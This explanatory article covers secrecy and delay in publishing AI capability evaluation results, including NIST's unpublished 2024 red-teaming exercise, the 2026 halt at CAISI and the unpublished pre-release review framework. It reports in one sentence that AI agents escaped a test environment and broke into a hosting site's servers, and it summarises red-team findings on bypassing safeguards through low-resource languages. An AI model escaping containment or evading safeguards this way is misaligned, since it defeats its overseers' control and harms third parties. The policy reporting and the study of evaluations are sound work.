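# Secrecy and delayed disclosure of capability evaluation results for AI systems

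## What a capability evaluation result is and the ways it can be withheld

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or solving research problems in mathematics. It differs from a test of how the system tends to behave, such as whether it flatters its users. Developers run capability evaluations on their own models, and governments and independent groups run them too, sometimes before the public can use the model, which is called pre-deployment testing. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and organizations that adopt AI use them to see which tasks it could take over. Many of those who use the results never see them in full. Testers publish some results months late or with parts missing, and never publish others, citing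 national security, commercial confidentiality or other reasons.

Developers that publish evaluation results usually do so in a system card (also called a model card at some companies), which reports on a model's tests and safeguards. The card often comes out around the time of the model's public release. By then the company's staff may have been using the model for weeks or months, a practice called internal deployment.

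CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In 2026 it became CAISSI. Its job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced models so that governments understand how safe they are. The American center was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's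 budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). METR is a US nonprofit that measures the capabilities of advanced AI agents and publishes evidence about them. It takes no funding from AI companies but does use free tokens from them (tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure model use).

### How a test is run

Draft guidance from January 2026, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The tester's choices at each stage can change the score.

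A capability evaluation starts with a set of tasks, some of which are plain questions with known answers. Testers often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a marker hidden in a practice computer system. Directly testing whether a model could cause large-scale harm would itself be dangerous, so testers often measure a harmless stand-in and then have to argue that it is a good one. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking. So a low score in one area doesn't settle how much help the model would give in another.

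Next the tester tries to get the model to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. The tester can reword the prompts, adjust settings such as how random the output is, or train the model further on similar tasks. They can also build software around the model (a "scaffold") that lets it use the internet, manage files or review its own work. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Tuning the model on the same tasks used to grade it can inflate its score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

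A result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from UK AISI, ran each model five times on each task and let it submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many academic fields, the chance to resubmit raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model after each try whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Which condition is more realistic depends on the use. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, while someone asking for medical advice may not find out for a long time whether it was right.

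Someone also has to decide what counts as success. Software can check whether a program passes its tests, and a second language model often grades open-ended answers against a rubric that experts wrote. Some tests give partial credit. UK AISI's hacking exercise "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, and a model earns credit for each one it completes. For most tasks, McFadyen and colleagues counted the task as solved if any submission in a run was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

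The remaining choice is whether to test with safeguards on or off. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A test without them measures what the model could do for someone who got around them, and a test with them measures how well they work. Testing without safeguards usually requires a "helpful-only" version of the model that doesn't refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises the problem that outside testers who have only the commercial product can mistake a refusal for an inability. Testers may also treat the two kinds of test as separate jobs. For example, the guide for outside evaluators by NAAIMES (2026), an international network, does not cover safeguard testing.

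The two kinds of test can give very different results, as an experiment with models that are now old shows. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge of chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70 to 75 percent correctly. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Readers given only the knowledge scores would have missed this difference, and they could not have learned how much o1 knew from its refusals alone. Bowen and colleagues found that most companies at the time reported one kind of test or the other.

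### Why a bare score says little

An invented developer, Larkfield, tests a new model on ten hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and the safeguards off. The model solves four tasks on every attempt and another four on one attempt out of five, and it never solves the last two. Larkfield then turns the safeguards on, and the model refuses every task except one of the four it always solves and the two it never solves.

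| What Larkfield counts | Arithmetic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once, safeguards off | 8 of 10 tasks | 80% |
| Successful attempts, safeguards off | 24 of 50 attempts | 48% |
| Tasks solved every time, safeguards off | 4 of 10 tasks | 40% |
| Tasks solved at least once, safeguards on | 1 of 10 tasks | 10% |

Every figure in the table is accurate, and all describe the same model on the same tasks. A reader who learns only that the model "scored 48 percent on hacking" can't tell whether it solves every task about half the time or solves some reliably and others almost never. The reader also can't compare it with a rival whose score of 60 percent allowed twenty attempts.

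Real results vary just as much. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports models' time horizons on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes when the testers let it use 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours when they let it use 50 million. For models at the current frontier, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain, because AISI elsewhere gives the longest task in its hacking suite as 12 hours, so the estimate seems to rest partly on extrapolation. Still, the estimates clearly rise with the token budget, and if a model's score is still climbing when the tester stops the run, the published number is a lower bound on its capability.

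The effect isn't universal. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, average scores rose by about 0.3 points. But readers can't know in advance whether the budget matters much for a given test, which is a reason to report it.

A result also depends on the version of the model. Anthropic gave UK AISI two successive versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first to solve both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A score for "Mythos Preview" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester identifies the version. A complete evaluation result consists of the score or finding, the model version, the test conditions and the effort the tester put in, so an organization can publish the score and still withhold much of the result.

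### Five ways of withholding a result

The simplest way to withhold a result is *no publication*. Suppose Larkfield tests whether its model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, files the report, and never mentions it outside the company. Outsiders don't know the result, and probably don't know there was a test.

*Delay* means that the result is published late. For example, Larkfield finishes a biology test in March and publishes the full result in October. Until then, an outsider can't tell whether the result is delayed or will never appear, so often the most anyone can say about a recent test is that its result is unpublished.

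*Redaction* means removing part of a document before publishing it. Larkfield publishes its report on chemistry tests but blacks out two pages that contained the questions and the model's answers. Readers still know that something is missing and roughly where.

*Selective reporting* gives readers no sign that anything was withheld. If Larkfield runs six tests of the same ability and publishes only the four on which its model did well, readers of the published table can't tell that there were two more. This can bias their picture of the model even when every published number is right. Omitting the conditions of a test is similarly hard to detect. If Larkfield prints "80 percent" without adding that the model had five attempts at each task, only readers who already know to ask will notice the omission.

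In *disclosure to a restricted audience*, the tester shares the result but limits who gets it. Larkfield sends the full results of its hacking evaluation to a government agency and to thirty banks that have signed confidentiality agreements, but tells the public only that it "conducted extensive testing".

These can overlap. The banks might get a redacted copy, and the public might get a selection a year later.

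### Who can be told

The possible audiences for a result are the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator, a government, trusted customers and the public. A result can be shared with any of these and kept secret from the rest, so calling it "disclosed" means little without saying to whom.

Evaluation results often don't spread outward from the developer. A government tester, for example, can hold a finding that the developer hasn't seen. In its account of early testing, UK AISI wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might relate to national security. It also wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and it looked for ways to share enough for companies to trust its results without revealing its full methods. Information can also be restricted within a government. UK AISI divided its own staff into groups with named lists, gave each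 group only what it needed to know, and used code names for every major company and every round of pre-deployment testing.

Outside evaluators may not be free to publish results they produced themselves. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the ways a company can protect its secrets when it gives evaluators access. They also report that evaluators typically work with limited information about the model, and for days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo, another outside tester, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even readers who receive the whole result may be unable to check it. Replication, in which an independent party repeats the test and gets a compatible answer, requires continued access to the same version of the model, which a published report doesn't provide.

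### Three clocks for measuring delay

Disclosure delay is the time from a starting event to the publication of the result. Three starting events are common, and the measured delay can differ greatly depending on which one is used. The *test clock* starts when the tester finishes the test, the *internal-use clock* starts when the company's staff first use the model in their work, and the *release clock* starts when the public gets access to the model.

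Suppose that Larkfield's year goes as follows, with the full result appearing on July 1.

| Date | Event | Clock that starts | Days until July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Staff begin using the model in their daily work | Internal-use clock | 121 |
| April 1 | Larkfield finishes its hacking tests | Test clock | 91 |
| June 1 | Larkfield releases the model and announces a score of 80 percent | Release clock | 30 |
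| July 1 | Larkfield publishes a system card with the score, model version and test conditions | | |

Larkfield can truthfully say that the public waited 30 days, but it is also true, as a critic could point out, that the company knew the result for three months and that its staff worked with the model for four months before anyone outside could read about its hacking ability. Someone who accepts the 80 percent figure alone as the result would count only to June 1, which reduces these periods to 0, 61 and 91 days respectively.

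The start of the test clock can be hard to determine. UK AISI estimated that its quickest automated tests take a few days to run, but one to two weeks including the time staff need to check the results and write them up. A gap of that length between the last run and the report can reflect ordinary work. The release clock is the easiest for outsiders to use because release dates are public, while the other dates often stay inside the company or the testing body. However, the release clock never starts if the company never releases the model.

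## US government test findings that were not published: NIST's 2024 red-teaming exercise and the 2026 halt at CAISI

In October 2024 the US standards institute NIST helped run an exercise in which researchers spent two days attacking AI systems. The participants wrote a report on their findings, but NIST did not publish it. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The main findings of the 2024 exercise are known in outline because participants have talked about it, but outsiders often can't tell even which models CAISI has tested since the halt.

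### How the 2024 exercise worked

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points. NIST's exercise was part of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a program it launched in spring 2024. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), one aim was to tell participating organizations whether their systems would be safe, secure, private and fair once in use. NIST partnered with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI systems. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), anyone in the United States could enter an online qualifying round, and Humane Intelligence asked companies to donate access to AI products for office work.

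Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, who worked on the exercises, give the fullest account of the design in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). They enrolled 457 volunteers for the online round to attack three language models set up as everyday services. The volunteers tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors or nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a guide to films and television. The stakes were low, but the scores showed which volunteers were good at getting a model to break its rules.

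The organizers then picked a team from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person stage. (Press accounts put the number of people there at about 40, so others may have joined.) It took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security held in Arlington, Virginia, on October 24 to 26. Four companies had applied to have their products attacked and had met the organizers' criteria. The Decoder, in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, an account of an August 2025 investigation by the magazine WIRED, lists the four targets:

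- Llama, Meta's language model, which anyone can download
- Anote, a platform for building AI models
- the avatar generator of Synthesia, a company that makes videos with artificial presenters
- a security system from Robust Intelligence, a company that Cisco has since bought

The exercise tested both the companies' software and NIST AI 600-1, the institute's own guidance on the risks of generative AI. Two red teams used a purpose-built interface to provoke bad outputs in six risk categories from the guidance, including disinformation, leaks of private data and unhealthy emotional attachment to an AI system. They then had to judge how useful those categories were to someone attacking a product.

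### What the testers found

The participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. They also reported that NIST's definitions of some risk categories were too vague to be useful in practice.

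The number 139 mainly reflects how well the safeguards held. Without the report, readers don't know how many of the methods applied to each product, how reliably each method worked, or how much harm the resulting answers could have done.

Even so, publishing the specific findings would have helped people who did not attend. Company representatives were there, so Meta had a chance to learn directly about the weakness in other languages, but businesses that had downloaded Llama and built products on it did not. Organizations using NIST AI 600-1 to plan their own tests could also have learned which categories had caused trouble.

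Publishing working attacks also carries a risk, since others can copy them. NIST could have dealt with this by leaving out the exact prompts and publishing the rest, including the criticism of its framework, which would not have helped attackers. But none of the public explanations for why the report was not published mentions this risk.

### Why the report did not appear

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. In *unofficial publication*, a blog post from September 2025, one of the red teamers writes that the report "we wrote" never came out, adds that it was January 2025, the month Trump took office, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". The post is first-hand evidence that the report existed and that its writers expected it to be published. The red teamer only hints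 at a reason and doesn't claim to have heard one from NIST.

An anonymous participant suspected that officials suppressed the report because of political resistance to anything connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had lost interest in this kind of harm and was turning its attention to the use of AI in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST staff member said that it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden, and compared the situation with past political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. If that is right, the change of president can't be the whole explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, and no known document gives a reason. The claim of a political motive therefore relies on anonymous sources, although the non-publication itself is well supported.

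In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for the kind of red teaming tried in the exercise. The plan also ordered NIST to revise its risk framework and remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change". The unpublished report had criticized the same framework for different reasons.

The organizers have been careful in describing the government's role. Kennedy and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at a workshop of the conference that had hosted the exercise. They name NIST as the partner for the online round but refer to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" for the in-person stage, although Axios had linked NIST to both stages before the exercise took place. They call the results of the in-person stage scientifically significant and list them as a topic of their talk, but the paper contains only the design, not the findings. A little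 over nine months passed between the end of the exercise and WIRED's account, which gave the public a journalist's summary. The report itself was still unpublished when the participant wrote the blog post in September 2025.

### What CAISI published before the halt

CAISI and the ARIA program are separate parts of NIST, and CAISI had a record of publishing. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he complained that censorship and regulation had been "used under the guise of national security". According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the center was to assess both American and foreign systems, and its tasks included looking for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' technology.

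CAISI published unfavorable findings about the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a report titled "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks". A year after the center was renamed, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, cited the report in a letter that defended the center's research as good for American competitiveness.

CAISI also published *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post on its research blog about a contest it had run with partners including the security company Gray Swan. Participants competed to develop new attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Red-teaming research was evidently publishable under the Trump administration, at least when the subject was security, so the method of the 2024 ARIA exercise probably did not keep its report from being published. The subject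 matter, which included disinformation and emotional attachment, is a likelier obstacle.

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since the Biden administration, so it now had arrangements with most of the leading American developers. It was the main government body that tested models before release and told the public about their capabilities.

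### The instruction to stop

CAISI soon removed the announcement of the new agreements. White House officials had told it to do so while they finished an executive order on testing AI models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump signed the order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The following week the *Journal* reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. The center continued testing models internally and working with other agencies.

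The *Journal*'s account of the instruction, Cairncross's part in it and the removal of the announcement relies on unnamed sources. They also described a dispute within the administration, saying that the order was a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in testing. According to the same sources, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not address the halt in the statement the *Journal* printed.

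The reported reason for the halt was partly procedural and implied an end date. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* cites an early August Axios report that the White House had met the order's deadline for setting up a voluntary testing framework. Three months later, on November 8, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. Either the administration considered the order unfinished, or the halt continued after the reported reason for it no longer applied.

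The center still published advice after it stopped publishing findings about particular models. On October 16, by then renamed CAISSI, it joined the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test powerful AI agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets past its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* that the last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

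### Chinese and American models

The clearest complaint about missing results concerns Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, made it in a letter to Lutnick on August 13. Khanna (2026) argued that CAISI should keep studying how Chinese models manipulate their outputs, and wrote that "these results are no longer being published". The press release for the letter, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), describes the missing material as information on the models' propaganda and censorship.

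Khanna's letter shows that the halt was not total. He quoted a July 2026 evaluation by CAISI and UK AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers found that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" or offensive hacking operations. The evaluation came after the reported instruction to stop, yet at least part of it was available to Khanna. UK AISI may have released it, since a White House order doesn't bind a British body. Another possibility is that officials allowed the security findings to be published but dropped those on propaganda, in which case Khanna was objecting to selective reporting.

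The DeepSeek report that Budd cited and the Kimi evaluation that Khanna cited are both about Chinese models. For American models, the developer has sometimes published the government's test findings itself. CyberScoop describes a blog post by OpenAI about what it learned from the American and British institutes' tests of its products, including tests related to hacking and to chemical and biological dangers. In a post like that, the company chooses which of the government's findings to include and how to word them.

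Confidentiality could be an innocent reason for such a difference. DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download their models, so CAISI can test them without asking and owes the companies no confidentiality. American developers voluntarily hand over unreleased models that contain trade secrets, and a company might refuse to take part again if the government published an embarrassing report about its next product. But the difference also suits an administration that wants American companies to lead and renamed the center partly to guard against foreign threats. Two examples aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, or even whether CAISI had a rule. Either way, a published list of a Chinese model's weaknesses is of little use for comparing models without results from the same tests on its American rivals.

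### Who runs the center

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in the year of the halt. In April a former Anthropic researcher took over as director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials told the *Journal* that they attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director.

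On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The story, which CNA summarized in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cites an unnamed White House official for the move. It also cites a senior Commerce official who said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross already had a role in managing CAISI when he reportedly told it in June to stop publishing, and the instruction looks more like an order from one of its managers than interference from another agency.

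In November, the Associated Press reported that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. Instead it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI), led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

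Informal reporting makes it harder to establish who decided what. The center is formally part of the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary answers to Congress for it. If someone in the White House phoned the center with an instruction to withhold a finding, the department might have no record of it.

### Security, influence and the fear of muted findings

The argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on a new model that can carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could show attackers which tasks the model is good at and how testers got it to perform them. The argument is stronger for an unreleased model, because the report might be published before anyone has had time to prepare. On this view it makes sense for security agencies, which seldom publish, to control the results. Analysts told the *Journal* that CAISI could share findings with the public and other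 researchers because it was a civilian agency, and that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

However, the security argument applies to only some of CAISI's work. The center's job was to run unclassified evaluations, and it had published a report on DeepSeek's weaknesses. Findings about propaganda and censorship, the results that Khanna missed, are of little use to an attacker. Testers can also publish a score, the model version and the test conditions while withholding the tasks themselves. Halting all assessments loses much more information than security concerns justify, unless officials meant the halt as a short pause while they worked out which findings were sensitive.

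According to the Associated Press, some people think the center's move toward the White House could bring it prominence and money by putting it closer to the president. The center has a small budget, no permanent head and no power to make companies cooperate. The White House official who spoke to The Information said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. A finding that reaches the person deciding whether to object to a model's release may also do more good than a report that few people read.

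Critics fear that the same closeness will let officials change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He argued that officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions.

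No one has produced evidence that officials have changed a CAISI finding. But a well-funded center whose reports go straight to the White House could have great influence and still see its findings watered down, so the hope for influence and the fear of interference could both be justified. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished report has been altered. If CAISI published its results, researchers could compare them with their own tests and notice a verdict that seemed too mild.

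Publication would also let others check the center's methods. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's unpublished tests have this flaw. The article compares AI with cars, which government researchers crash into walls before analyzing the data and sharing it with the public. The comparison is weaker for AI tests involving weapons or hacking, because their results could help someone cause harm in a way that crash-test results don't.

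### Who could ask for the results

Members of Congress from both parties have advocated for the center. Budd sent copies of his June letter to the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the director of the National Security Agency. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it was limiting access to advanced models, and requested an unclassified answer "with a classified annex if necessary". The same format would also work for test results, since it separates sensitive material from what the public can read. Ten days later, Khanna wrote to ask about the missing leadership and publications.

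Letters from individual members of Congress are easy to ignore. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Lutnick on October 16 that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years and had "failed to produce a single responsive document". She set a deadline of November 6. Her complaint appears in House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). It concerns her requests to the department in general, so it doesn't show what happened to questions about CAISI. As members of the minority party, neither she nor Khanna could issue a subpoena.

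That will change in January 2027, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate, among other things, how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could also demand CAISI's unpublished assessments, though it would first have to find out which ones exist.

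## The unpublished US framework for pre-release model review and the lawsuit to obtain it

Executive Order 14409, which officials were implementing when they reportedly halted CAISI's reports, also called for a government review of powerful AI models before their release. Officials finished the rules for the review by August 1, 2026 and went over them with a group of technology companies, but the White House declined to publish them. On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the rules. The suit does not seek the results of any model's tests, so even a complete win would not make them public.

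### What the order requires

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War 60 days to complete two tasks. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

Under part (a), they had to develop "a classified benchmarking process" to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. Part (a) mentions no other danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it.

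The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", and the order has no provision for telling the public. The next sentence gives the NSA director authority over "such a determination", which most naturally means deciding which models count as covered. But Budd, the Republican senator who defended CAISI's research, read it as the power to decide when to share the assessments. If he is right, the NSA director decides whether even a model's developer sees the government's findings.

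Part (b) calls for a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to ask whether a model they are building counts as covered, to give the government early access to covered models, and to help the government select "trusted partners" who would also get early access. The government's access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which would protect the developer's secrets but could also stop government testers from publishing their findings.

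Under part (c), the section does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the review may not feel optional, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, raises the concern that major developers could decline to take part, leaving gaps in coverage.

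The order describes the benchmarking process in part (a) as classified, but not the framework in part (b), so keeping the framework secret required a further decision. The order also doesn't define "covered frontier model", so a developer can't tell from the text whether its model qualifies.

### The 30-day window

Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before developers plan to release it "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often misstate this timing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes access "for up to 30 days before release", which most readers would take to mean public release. The 30-day period replaced a 90-day review that officials had considered, according to Mondaq.

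Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the first section, plans to give a model to thirty banks on September 1 and to the public on December 1. Under the order, the government's access could begin on August 2, 121 days before the public release, and the banks would also have the model for the last 91 of those days. The common misreading would start the government's access on November 1. The government and the banks could learn a lot about the model's hacking ability before the public release, and the order sets no date by which anyone must tell the public.

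### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two models without any voluntary framework. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 resumed first for a limited set of trusted partners that government agencies had designated but not publicly named. BIS lifted all the controls on June 30.

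The complaint also says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites the complaint in another lawsuit, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, for this figure. The figure is therefore one litigant's allegation repeated by another, not a quotation from a published directive.

Little is public about the evidence behind the controls. The Congressional Research Service refers to a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", but neither its briefing nor Protect Democracy's filings identify a test, a score or a tester. Outsiders can't tell from these documents whether BIS relied on government tests, Anthropic's own results or something else, or what changed by June 30. Anthropic might have added safeguards, further tests might have reassured officials, or the two sides might have reached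 a deal.

Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer at Protect Democracy, says in a sworn statement (*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, 2026) that legal experts reacted by arguing that any government power over the release of models needs meaningful standards and a defined process. They pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive had himself wanted such power to rest on "third-party assessment", with protection against political favoritism. A published test result would have let outsiders judge whether the June directive met that standard.

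Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to partners that officials had vetted. If so, officials were already helping to choose who got early access to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models more than a month before the framework was ready.

### The decision not to publish

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. The official added that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

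The next day several technology companies went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Forlini called it the "current draft", although officials had just said it was final.

Officials said they kept the framework secret for national security reasons and because the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework* adds the White House's argument that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a good reason to protect the benchmark, but a weaker reason to hide the terms on which companies submit their models. The claim that the document was still evolving has some support, since the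 administration was considering extending the framework to open models. But an agency can publish a document that it expects to revise, as NIST did in January with its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations.

People across the political spectrum objected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision disappointing. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed his own request for the framework.

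On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the White House to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns of a loss of public trust and argues that more public discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China. The Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August wanted the rules to have a basis in law. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) calls for a public framework, developed with Congress, that would let companies and their customers "understand the rules of the road".

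Protect Democracy described the practical harms of secrecy in its complaint. A company that officials don't choose as a trusted partner can't find out why, and its competitors may know things about the next model that it doesn't. Independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for the failure that occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They might duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that they assume it has filled. El-Mallawany also cites an essay by Jake Taylor, whom she identifies as CAISI's founding director. He argued for public, standardized testing tools and thought the value of trusted, independent standards outweighed any risk from disclosing them.

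### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent the same Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request to BIS, the Treasury Department, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. FOIA lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. The group asked for the framework's text, participating companies and legal authority. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July under a different section of the order.

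Protect Democracy states in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information" and that its request excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It wants records of the review's "procedural and contractual architecture." These records could show who may see a test result and whether a developer may publish it, but not the result itself.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, and the rules might be out of date before anyone outside could read them. The agencies had ten days by law to decide whether to do so. On the tenth day, ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed. The science office replied that it couldn't accept requests sent as attachments and asked for the text in the body of an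 email. BIS and Treasury had not acknowledged the request by September 1, according to El-Mallawany.

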